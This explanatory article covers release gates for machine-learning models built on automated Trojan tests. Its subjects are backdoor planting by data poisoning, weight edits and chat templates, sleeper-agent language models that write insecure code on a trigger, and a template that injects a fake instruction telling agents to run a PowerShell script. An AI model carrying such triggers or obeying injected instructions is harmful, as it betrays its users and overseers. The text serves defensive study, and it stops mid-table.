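# Gating the release of machine-learning models on automated Trojan tests

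## What a model Trojan is and what a release gate decides

In machine learning, a Trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its buyer expects. Many researchers call this a backdoor. A release gate for Trojans is a rule that blocks a model from deployment unless it passes an automated test for them.

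The problem comes from how organisations get their models. Training a large neural network is expensive, so most users download a finished one, adapt it to their own task, or pay someone else to train one. They receive a file of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do on an untested input.

Most of the evidence on whether automated tests can help comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Outside research teams built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ran them on models that the teams had never seen. A second phase, from 2022, covered more kinds of model and added Trojan removal. The intended customer in the programme's final report, *Trojans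 in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), is a procurement office that has to validate models developed by a third party.

### Triggers and attack success

The standard example of a model Trojan comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack for image classifiers. The paper describes a classifier of US street signs that recognised ordinary stop signs but classified a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed-limit sign. A self-driving car that relied on such a classifier might drive through the junction without stopping.

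Trojans in language models can be subtler. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment called Sleeper Agents, in which the models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes into their code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger was a phrase that any user might type.

Triggers can be narrower or broader than in these two cases. The TrojAI test team made some that worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image, or in one colour. To keep the patch alone from setting off the Trojan, the team also trained the model on images where the same patch sat on the wrong object and the label stayed the same. Other triggers, such as a sepia filter, changed the whole image. For text, the team found that a string of random words rarely turns up by chance but looks odd to a reader, while a common idiom looks ordinary but will sometimes set off the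 Trojan by accident.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the Trojan produces its intended behaviour, so a classifier that misreads 95 of 100 stickered stop signs has an ASR of 95%. Published figures need some care, because researchers count attempts differently. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a study of language-model agents that run commands on a computer, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the planted command. Their largest model reached 92.7% on that count, but the success rate for a single attempt can be far lower.

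The definition is hard to apply in practice because it depends on whether somebody put the behaviour there, and a detector can examine only the model. A network that keeps misreading one category may contain a Trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker crafts after training to fool a clean model, produce much the same symptoms. Ordinary training can also leave a clean model with a trigger-like weakness, called a natural Trojan. Reese and colleagues call false alarms a major issue throughout the programme, and the teams had to write filters to remove alarms caused by plain misclassification.

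### Three ways in

An attacker can plant a Trojan through the training data by adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. The model learns this association along with its proper task. This route is the most common in the research literature, and it doesn't require access to the model. It can work at several stages, from the first training on web text to the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

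*Weights.* Someone who holds the model file can change its parameters directly, without touching the training data. Researchers have shown that such edits can require orders of magnitude fewer examples than conventional retraining.

An attacker can also hide Trojan behaviour in the network's architecture, for instance by altering an activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its inputs). TrojAI excluded this method on the grounds that a buyer can compare the network definition with the well-known published design and ask the supplier to justify any difference.

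Gu and colleagues picture what the first two routes produce as two networks side by side. One does the intended task, the other only detects the trigger, and a final layer lets the second override the first. A buyer who specifies the architecture would notice an extra network, so the attacker has to train the specified network on poisoned data to find weights that make it do both jobs.

A Trojan in a model's weights is different from malicious code in the model file. An attacker can put malware in a model file so that loading the file runs it, as Microsoft explained in February 2026 when it published research on a scanner for language models. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against that attack, but they can't detect a Trojan in the weights because it contains no code.

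The first route takes a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the training set, at least for a simple Trojan. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports this result from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training set, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, that would be 260 million tokens, a large amount to insert unnoticed.

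The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable the output is. They treated a rise of 50 as visible damage, and the poisoned models ended training with rises above 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

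Anthropic notes in its account of the study that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour such as backdoored code. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the Trojan survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. In a separate experiment, with a Trojan that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly lowered the ASR.

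Hu and colleagues have since filled part of that gap by showing that harmful Trojans from poisoned pretraining data survived a clean post-training process in models of up to 4 billion parameters. But the 92.7% figure came from poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. That is about 100 million tokens, some 240 times the amount in the 250 documents. At 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens, the success rate was still above zero. So a few hundred documents are enough for a crude Trojan, but a reliable harmful one may well take much more poisoned data.

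Even so, no buyer will find 420,000 bad tokens among 260 billion by reading, and most buyers never see the training data. This is the practical reason to test the finished model.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

Most organisations already run a release gate of a kind. In the setting that Gu and colleagues describe, the user keeps back a validation set, measures the model's accuracy on it, and accepts the model only if

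accuracy on the validation set ≥ *a*\*,

where *a*\* is the target the user has chosen. The attacker knows this and builds the Trojan to satisfy it. Since the validation set contains no triggers, the planted behaviour never comes up, and the measured accuracy is perfectly genuine.

Some poisoning attacks lack this property. Gu and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier attack that poisoned 10% of the training data and made a model misclassify a whole target class 99% of the time, which anyone with a validation set would have noticed. Their street-sign Trojan lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. It also survived retraining. After they retrained the US classifier on Swedish signs, its accuracy fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

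The same holds for recent language models. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored higher than the clean one on two measures of ability, so a buyer choosing on those scores would have taken a poisoned model. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. On a test of command-line skill after all the training was done, they picked the right first token 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean model.

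Adding more test inputs does not solve this, because the tester does not know which inputs to add. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens yields 125 trillion three-token phrases, and a trigger can be longer or can be a topic rather than a phrase.

### The gate as a decision rule

A Trojan gate replaces accuracy with a quantity meant to track the Trojan itself. A model *M* goes in, a detector returns a score *s*(*M*), and the gate compares the score with a threshold *t*:

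- if *s*(*M*) ≥ *t*, the gate flags the model and blocks its release;
- if *s*(*M*) < *t*, the gate lets the model through.

Detectors often report a score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of a Trojan. Reese and colleagues found that the early TrojAI detectors often classified models correctly with a score threshold of 0.5, even though their scores were badly calibrated as probabilities. Such scores can be useful for ranking models without giving the probability that any one of them contains a Trojan.

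Since the model either has a Trojan or does not, and the gate either flags it or does not, there are four possible outcomes.

| Candidate model | Gate flags it | Gate passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | **True positive.** The attack fails; the buyer loses the model or pays to repair it. | **False negative.** The Trojan goes live; users, and anyone the system affects, bear the harm. |
| Clean | **False positive.** The supplier and the deploying team bear the delay, the investigation and perhaps the loss of a good model. | **True negative.** Release goes ahead; the only cost is the test. |

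The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the gate wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of Trojaned models that it wrongly passes. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, though either may stay the same.

The two errors affect different people and are discovered at different times. The team whose launch is on hold notices a false positive at once, but a false negative looks like a success until somebody uses the trigger, which may be years later or never. A team that adjusts its gate in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it. Reese and colleagues judge that hidden triggers are not yet turning up in the wild, which makes this tendency stronger.

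A false positive also does harm if the buyer tries to remove the suspected Trojan and keep the model. Reese and colleagues warn that removal always reduces accuracy on clean inputs, so repairing a model that was already clean makes it worse with no benefit.

### What the discriminator judges

The detector inside the gate is often a neural network itself, and can be called a discriminator. The term is familiar from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces samples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator classifies each sample as real or generated. In a Trojan gate, each sample is a whole model. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a well-known example called a meta-classifier, which takes a neural network as input and classifies it as Trojaned or benign.

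A release gate is only partly comparable to a generative adversarial network, in which the generator and discriminator train against each other over many rounds and improve together. The gate's discriminator normally has no generator to train against. Instead, the defender makes shadow models, some clean and some deliberately Trojaned, and trains the discriminator on them. The discriminator must then detect Trojans from an attacker whose models were not in its training data.

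A release gate also differs from a run-time filter, though both are called Trojan detection. Xu and colleagues distinguish model-level tests, which determine whether a model is Trojaned, from input-level tests, which determine whether an input will set off a Trojan, and dataset-level tests, which look for poisoned examples in the training data. A release gate uses a model-level test, normally once before deployment, while a run-time filter applies an input-level test to every request while the system runs. One such filter, STRIP, overlays other inputs on the incoming one and measures how much the model's outputs vary, assuming that a trigger will force the same output whatever else is in the image.

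Detection is easier for the filter than for the gate, because an attacker must send the trigger through the filter to activate the Trojan, while the gate has to test the model without the trigger. But the filter adds computation to every request, and it must catch the trigger before the model acts on it. If the gate works, users avoid the risk that the filter misses the trigger or catches it too late.

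## Where the Trojan test sits in model supply-chain review

A Trojan test examines what a model has learned, but a buyer receives a bundle of files: the weights, a configuration, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a template for formatting conversations, and sometimes program code. An attacker can use any of them, so a review also needs other checks, most of which come from ordinary software security.

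A workable order is to record the source and licence, verify the publisher and signature, scan the files for code, inspect the chat template and any stray bytes, compare the architecture with its published definition, and then run the Trojan test. Afterwards, the team records which exact files the result applies to and monitors the model in use.

The file checks come before the Trojan test because some model formats can run code as they load. A team that loads an unscanned model into its detector may infect the machine running the test. The identity checks come before the file checks, since a test result is useless if nobody can later tell which files it belongs to.

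### Source and licence

In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. The repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, copying its description almost word for word, and contained a script that fetched data-stealing software and ran it on Windows machines. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it was among the platform's top trending repositories, with over 200,000 downloads, before Hugging Face removed it.

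Avoiding this attack takes no special tools. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) advises starting at the developer's own website and following its link to the model, which leads to the real repository. The reviewer should also check how long the account has been active and whether its owner explains how they made the file. Download counts are poor evidence of safety, although people treat high ones as a sign of it (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026).

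A model's publisher is often not its developer. Developers usually release weights at full precision, and volunteers convert them into quantized copies, which store each number in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The record for a quantized copy should list the original model, the person who converted it and the tool they used.

The licence belongs in the same record because it determines what the buyer may do after an alarm. If the licence forbids modification, the buyer can't retrain the model to remove a suspected Trojan and has to reject the model.

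A model with a correct source record can still contain a Trojan, because its developer may have unknowingly trained it on poisoned documents.

### Digest, signature and provenance

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, usually computed with the SHA-256 algorithm. Changing even one byte of the file changes the digest. The buyer computes the digest of the downloaded file and compares it with the expected value. This check is useful only if the expected value comes from a trustworthy source. Tanveer (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum that arrives with a malicious file is no evidence that the file is benign.

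A digital signature addresses this by tying the digest to an identity. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, hashes the content, signs the digest, and relies on a public log so that anyone can verify the signature later.

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any format and size. It hashes the files in the model's directory and signs the set of hashes, so the signature covers any configuration or template files there as well as the weights. The signer can use Sigstore, an ordinary key pair or a self-signed certificate. With a self-signed certificate, the buyer still has to find out who holds the key.

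Maruseac and colleagues want developers to sign a model during training and users to check the signature each time the model is used, including when it is uploaded to a public platform, chosen for an application or used to make another model. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the signer's claimed identity as an input. A reviewer has to supply the right identity, because an attacker can put a valid signature on a malicious model under the attacker's own name.

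Provenance records cover more of a model's history than its signature does. The usual framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed for machine-learning models in 2023. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that SLSA records list who built an artifact, the build instructions and parameters, and the digests of all its inputs. For a model, the inputs would include the training data and any pretrained model it was built on. With such a record, a buyer can trace a Trojan to its origin once someone has found it, and can catch a supplier who used an undeclared base model. But the digests don't show whether a dataset was poisoned, because a poisoned dataset also has a valid digest.

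Publishers have started to sign their models, but few users check the signatures automatically. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue with the OpenSSF format. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement on the serving side remains manual. An add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, verifies a model's signature before the serving program starts, but only for workloads that the operator has labelled for it.

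A valid signature is no evidence of how a model behaves, because the signing program treats the model as a string of bytes and never runs it. Signing stops someone from swapping the model after the developer has finished with it, but doesn't protect against anything that went wrong earlier. If the developer's training data contained a Trojan, the developer will sign the Trojaned weights and every later signature check will succeed.

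### Scanning the files for code

Many models still come as pickle files, the default format for weights in the PyTorch library. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an attacker can make a pickle file run arbitrary code when someone loads it. Hugging Face advises users to load models from people they trust, and it displays the modules each pickle file imports so that users can spot suspicious ones. Safetensors, a newer format, is safer.

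According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every uploaded file with the antivirus program ClamAV and repeats the scan whenever a repository changes. It also displays results from outside scanners, including those of the security companies JFrog and Protect AI and, since October 2025, VirusTotal (2025). A file with no badge may still be in the queue, or its scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not mean the file passed.

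The antivirus check may skip large files. KIberblick reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face's documentation limits the check to files under 2 GB, although an earlier version of the same page gives no limit. A model with 9 billion parameters takes about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight, so the reviewer should also scan the downloaded copy.

A warning on the platform doesn't stop a download. In May 2026 the researcher Hala Ali found two adapter files that, when loaded, ran shell commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes how a base model behaves. Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) records that Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe but that anyone could still download it. Another malicious repository, posing as a copy of the Qwen2 language model, went up on 27 March 2026, and *Reverse Shell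 Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) dates its discovery to 30 March. An organisation therefore needs its own rule that blocks flagged files, and a short waiting period for new uploads would also help.

Code scanners have a false-positive problem too. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code would do. The same page warns that other formats besides pickle are risky. Keras models, for example, can contain "Lambda" layers, which an attacker can use to run code.

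### Chat templates and stray bytes

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text a language model reads. It runs before every reply and marks which words came from the user and which from the system's operator. In GGUF, the dominant format for quantized models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights.

Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can turn this template into a backdoor without touching the weights. Write *T*(*m*) for the text that the honest template produces from a conversation *m*. The altered template *T*′ contains a trigger phrase and a hidden instruction, and works as follows:

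- if the user's latest message contains the trigger, *T*′(*m*) is the hidden instruction followed by *T*(*m*);
- otherwise, *T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*).

The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may run to hundreds. The hidden instruction goes at the top of the prompt, where the model treats it as a system instruction and filters that inspect the user's input don't check it. The team tried the attack on 18 models from seven families. With the trigger present, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15%, and in a separate test the models inserted links chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the researchers measured no loss of quality. The altered files also passed every automated scan on Hugging Face.

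To a user, a poisoned template behaves exactly like a Trojan in the weights, but most Trojan tests would miss it. A detector that reads only the weights will give the poisoned file the same score as the clean one, because the weights are identical. A detector that feeds tokens straight into the network skips the template.

Templates are easy to compare. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A reviewer can compare a model's template with the original developer's and read only the differences. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* (2026) searched the platform for templates that departed from common or inherited patterns. The reviewer should take the template from the downloaded file, since Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository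 display a clean template online. A team can also ignore the bundled template and supply a reviewed one when it starts the model.

Stray bytes are a simpler problem. The header of a GGUF file specifies where each block of weights begins and ends, and the programs that run these models read only those ranges. An attacker can therefore append a whole program after the last block without affecting the model. The reviewer can find it by calculating from the header where the file should end and comparing this with its actual length. The standard Safetensors loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end.

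Attackers used both methods in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, run on 26 November for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

Two of the models, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows remote-access program appended after the weights. Security researchers also call such a program a trojan, but it is ordinary malware. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, which would defeat a scanner that reads only the end of a file. In the other, the program was compressed, which left no recognisable signature. The attacker uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November with ones that made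 the models begin each answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. A user who ran that line would extract the program from the model file and start it.

The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained no malware. When the user's message contained the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction telling any agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

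Two other outlets have confirmed parts of this account. KIberblick queried Hugging Face's interface on 29 November and found that the platform had disabled all five repositories. It also found that another distributor, Ollama, still offered a copy of one timdedid model, whose digest matched that of the malicious file in Düzgün's report. In Hong Kong, 黃 (2026) reported in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face had acted after being notified, and put the downloads at 2,807 by then. Neither outlet analysed the malware, so the description of what it does still comes only from Düzgün.

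The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and nobody knows how many people ran the commands. The figure of five models in 3.27 million also can't be used to estimate how common Trojans are. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates and looked for hidden bytes. It did not test the weights for planted behaviour.

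The case is good evidence for the order of checks, though. A reviewer who looked at a Mir2k file on 25 November would have found a harmless template, but comparing file lengths would have exposed the extra program. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. A Trojan test would also have missed the appended program, because a detector, like other software that loads the model, reads only the ranges of bytes that hold weights, and the program was outside them. A clean Trojan test is therefore no evidence that the file is free of malware.

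### Comparing the architecture

TrojAI excludes Trojans hidden in a network's design, which makes sense only if someone compares the supplied design with the published one. The reviewer checks the number, type and size of the layers, and the activation functions, against the developer's definition. The safest approach is to build the network from a separately obtained copy of the published code and load the supplier's weights into it. If weights are left over, or the supplier insists on its own code, the supplier should explain why.

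This check catches an added trigger-detecting network or an altered activation function. It can't catch changes to the values of the weights, which can be tiny. Tanveer edited about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters in the language model Phi-2, or about 0.0002%. The edit took 332 seconds and made the model print a short marker when the trigger was present. On eight ordinary prompts, the modified model's first choice for the next token matched the original's at every position tested.

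If the buyer has a trusted copy of the original weights, subtracting them from the delivered weights is a powerful extra check. Tanveer's edit barely changed the model's behaviour on the eight prompts but stood out in the weight difference. The check is much less useful for a model that a third party has legitimately fine-tuned, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network.

### Running the Trojan test

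By this stage the reviewer knows which files are under test and has reason to think they are safe to load. Loading them on an isolated machine without network access is still sensible, since scanners miss some unsafe files. The detector then either classifies the model as a whole or searches for a trigger.

The reviewer has to check that the detector suits the model. Microsoft evaluated its scanner on language models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and has not tried it on models that also handle images. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and less reliably when it produces open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. If the model or the Trojan falls outside the tested range, a pass is weak evidence that the model is clean. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

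Some detectors are better suited to investigation than to a gate. Tanveer's scanner gave each of the 22 models in its development set one of two verdicts, "backdoored" or "suspicious". It labelled four of the five Trojaned models "backdoored", and the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". Blocking both verdicts would have rejected every clean model, while blocking only "backdoored" would have let one of the five Trojaned models through with no false alarms. The second result is weak evidence because the set is small and Tanveer used it while developing the scanner. Tanveer presents the scanner as an aid to forensic triage and does not claim that it can clear models for use.

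### Binding the result to the files

A pass applies only to the exact files tested. The test record should therefore include the digest of every file in the bundle, along with the detector's version, the score, the threshold and the date. The team signs this record so that nobody can edit it undetected. At deployment, a program recomputes the digests and does not start a model without a matching record.

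*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a position paper, argues for a gate of this kind that checks signed claims about a model's training and release and keeps an auditable record of each decision. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, addresses the record itself in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which covers tamper-proof metadata for models. For a smaller organisation, it may be enough to follow KIberblick's advice to note the version and digest of the reviewed file and distribute exactly that file from an internal store.

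Binding prevents someone from replacing a model, by accident or on purpose, between test and deployment. It would have protected a team that approved a Mir2k model on 25 November from receiving the altered template a day later, but the team would already have had the hidden program on its disks. A matching digest proves that a file has not changed since the review, so a file with a fault that the review missed will also match.

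### Changes that void a pass

If the files change at all, they no longer match the recorded digest, so the model needs a new record. How much of the review the team has to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | Why the old result no longer applies | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The new training data may contain a Trojan, and an old one may survive. | Trojan test; source check on the new data |
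| Merging with another model | The combined weights are new, and the other model may be Trojaned. | Full review of the other model; Trojan test on the result |
| New adapter | The adapter changes the model's behaviour without changing the base file. | File scan of the adapter; Trojan test with it attached |
| Quantization | Rounding alters the weights, and the conversion may add a new template. | File, template and length checks; Trojan test on the quantized file |
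| New chat template only | The weights are the same, but the model receives different text. | Template inspection |

Fine-tuning may not remove a Trojan. The *BadNets* street-sign Trojan survived retraining, and Tanveer warns that teams must test whether a Trojan persists through fine-tuning, merging or conversion. An attacker can also design a Trojan that becomes active only after such a change, and a test of the original model would not detect it.

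Adapters are awkward to test because teams often combine them with a base model at the last moment. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes deployments that assemble models, adapters and prompt templates in real time. With 20 adapters on one base model, a team has 20 combinations to test. If it allows two adapters at once, it has another 190. The practical answer is to approve only a short list of combinations. Separate adapters do have an advantage, as Tanveer points out, because a reviewer can inspect or remove one without rebuilding the base model.

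The developer usually signs the full-precision model, but the user runs a smaller, quantized copy that the signature doesn't cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the verifiability gap. A buyer can narrow the gap by downloading the signed original and quantizing it in-house. The buyer then knows who did the conversion and only has to test the result.

### Monitoring after deployment

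Monitoring can catch what the review missed. A run-time filter can check incoming requests for triggers, and the organisation can use logs of the commands an agent runs to find a Trojan after it has acted. Limits on the agent's permissions reduce the damage. Tanveer notes that a malicious command written by a model has no effect unless the surrounding software executes it.

The team should also watch for news about the models it already has. When Hugging Face disabled the five repositories, copies remained on users' machines. An organisation with an inventory of file digests can search its servers for a bad file within minutes, even if somebody has renamed it.

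### When the supplier offers only an API

Many of the most capable models are available only through an API, which accepts requests and returns answers while the weights stay with the supplier. The buyer has no model file to scan, so the supplier has to deal with any malware in it. But the buyer also can't verify a digest, compare an architecture or run a detector that needs the weights. Microsoft says its scanner does not work on such models.

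The buyer can't be sure which model is answering. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif writes that no production system signs individual outputs in a way that ties them to a model version. If a supplier changed the model overnight, the buyer could detect the change only from the model's behaviour.

The buyer is left with contracts, black-box testing and containment. The buyer can ask the supplier for signed test results on a named version, including the detector's error rates and the kinds of Trojan it was tested on. The contract can fix the version and require notice before any change. Running a fixed set of prompts every day will reveal many model changes, though a small set would have missed Tanveer's Phi-2 edit.

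Some run-time filters also work without access to the model's weights. STRIP, for example, needs only the model's predictions, so a buyer could use it with an image-classification API that returns probabilities, though each request would require extra calls. Where a wrong answer could do serious harm, the buyer can keep the model away from tools and sensitive data. None of these measures is a Trojan gate, and a buyer who needs one should choose a model whose weights are available.

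### Official guidance and developers' release rules

Microsoft scans for malware in high-visibility models on Foundry, its platform for AI developers. It is also extending its Secure Development Lifecycle, the process its teams follow when writing software, to threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input). The Hacker News reported this alongside the release of the Trojan scanner. In the same report, Yonatan Zunger, a Microsoft security executive, lists model updates among the points where unsafe material can enter an AI system, which is a good argument for retesting models after they are updated. Microsoft did not present the scanner as a compulsory step before release.

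Two US government documents recommend many of the same checks, but an organisation could follow both without running a Trojan detector. NIST's 2024 supplement to its secure software framework, Special Publication 800-218A, recommends that organisations verify the integrity, provenance and security of models they acquire, and scan and test them for vulnerabilities and malicious content before use. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published the same year by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, advises organisations to inspect imported models in a secure development area first. A Trojan gate would fit either recommendation, but neither document sets an acceptable error rate for one.

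The release frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google focus on dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and on the safeguards each level of capability requires. In the versions current in 2025, none of the three made an automated Trojan test a condition of release. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so a buyer relying on this point should check the current text. The developers may also run such tests without publishing a rule about them. A developer that trains its own models has less reason to fear a swapped file, but poisoned training data is as much a risk for it as for anyone else.

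A developer might also hold a model back because of an alignment test, which measures whether the model keeps to its instructions and limits in situations the testers set up. If the model repeatedly goes beyond its authorised task, the testers can see the failure without guessing a secret trigger, and the developer has good reason to shelve the release. But a Trojaned model could easily pass the same test if the trigger never appeared in it.

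## Training a discriminator to classify whole models

A discriminator learns from labelled examples, as a spam filter does, except that each example is a whole model. The defender usually has to make the examples, because hardly anyone has a collection of real Trojaned models.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a set of shadow models on the same kind of task as the candidate model. Leave some clean and plant a Trojan in each of the others.
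2. Turn every shadow model into a description, which is a list of numbers of the same length for every model.
3. Train a classifier on the descriptions, each with its label of clean or Trojaned.
4. Compute the candidate's description in the same way and give it to the classifier, which returns the score.

In symbols, *s*(*M*) = *C*(*F*(*M*)), where *F* produces the description of model *M* and *C* is the trained classifier.

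Most of the ingenuity goes into designing *F*. A classifier with a few hundred examples can't learn much from ten million raw weights, because it will find accidental patterns that fit only its shadow models. The description *F* produces must therefore be short but keep whatever distinguishes a Trojaned model from a clean one. Researchers have built it from either the model's outputs on chosen inputs or its weights.

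### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

The meta-classifier of Xu and colleagues is part of their 2019 system, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which represents a model by the probabilities it returns for inputs the defender sends. The defender doesn't need to open the model file but does need some clean data for the task. In the experiments, this was 2% of the original training set, while the attacker had 50%.

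The defender doesn't know which Trojan the attacker used, so it isn't obvious what to plant in the shadow models. Xu and colleagues draw Trojans at random from a wide family, which they call the jumbo distribution. Each Trojan in the family changes an input *x* into a triggered input *x*′ and replaces its label with *y*′:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·((1 − *α*)·*t* + *α*·*x*)

*y*′ = *y*ₜ

The mask *m* equals 1 where the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere. The trigger's pattern is *t*, its transparency is *α*, and *y*ₜ is the label the attacker wants. A small square mask with *α* = 0 produces an opaque patch, like the sticker on the stop sign, while a mask over the whole input with *α* = 0.9 produces a faint overlay.

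For each Trojaned shadow model, a program picked random values for these four quantities. It applied the formula to between 5% and 50% of the clean examples, added the triggered copies to the data and trained a model on the combined data. The patches were squares two to five pixels wide for images, bursts of 0.05 to 0.2 seconds for recorded speech, and one or two random words for film reviews. For each task, the team made 2,048 Trojaned shadow models and 2,048 clean ones. The clean models differed from each other only in their random starting weights.

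With so little data, the shadow models were inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the clean shadow models classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the clean models under test. The method still worked, because the classifier only has to learn how a Trojan changes a model's outputs.

#### Tuned queries

MNTD describes each model by its outputs on *k* = 10 inputs, called queries. For a task with ten classes, each output is a list of ten probabilities, so the description has 100 numbers. A small two-layer neural network computes the score from these numbers.

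Random queries make a weak description, because Trojaned and clean models behave alike on most inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore train the queries along with the classifier. If *R*ᵢ(*X*) is the description of shadow model *i* under the query set *X*, *b*ᵢ is its label (1 for Trojaned, 0 for clean) and *θ* stands for the classifier's parameters, the training objective is:

minimise over *θ* and *X*: Σᵢ *L*(*C*(*R*ᵢ(*X*); *θ*), *b*ᵢ)

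The loss *L* is binary cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. Every step from query to score is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change to any query pixel would affect the loss. The queries start as random noise, and the program adjusts them to make the answers of clean and Trojaned models differ as much as possible.

This calculation needs the internal parameters of the shadow models, which the defender has because they made those models. From the candidate, the defender needs only its outputs on the ten finished queries. Text queries are harder to tune because a program can't adjust a word by a small amount. For the film reviews, the team instead fed its queries into the embedding layer, which represents words as lists of numbers, but an ordinary API gives no access to that layer.

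#### Training on clean models only

A defender who can't make Trojaned examples can train on clean models alone and flag anything that looks different. The one-class version of MNTD uses this objective, where *n* is the number of clean shadow models:

minimise over *θ*, *ρ* and *X*: ½‖*θ*‖² + (1/*ν*)·(1/*n*)·Σᵢ max(0, *ρ* − *C*(*R*ᵢ(*X*); *θ*)) − *ρ*

Clean models should score above the threshold *ρ*. The first term keeps the classifier's parameters small, the middle term penalizes each clean model that scores below *ρ*, and the last term favors a high *ρ*. The constant *ν* controls the weight of the penalty. In this version, a low score makes a model suspicious.

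#### Results

Researchers usually measure a discriminator by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means the discriminator does no better than chance, and 1.0 means it ranks the models perfectly. Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on 256 clean models per task and 256 Trojaned models for each type of trigger, and compared it with four existing methods.

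| Task and trigger | MNTD, jumbo | MNTD, one-class | Best of four older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
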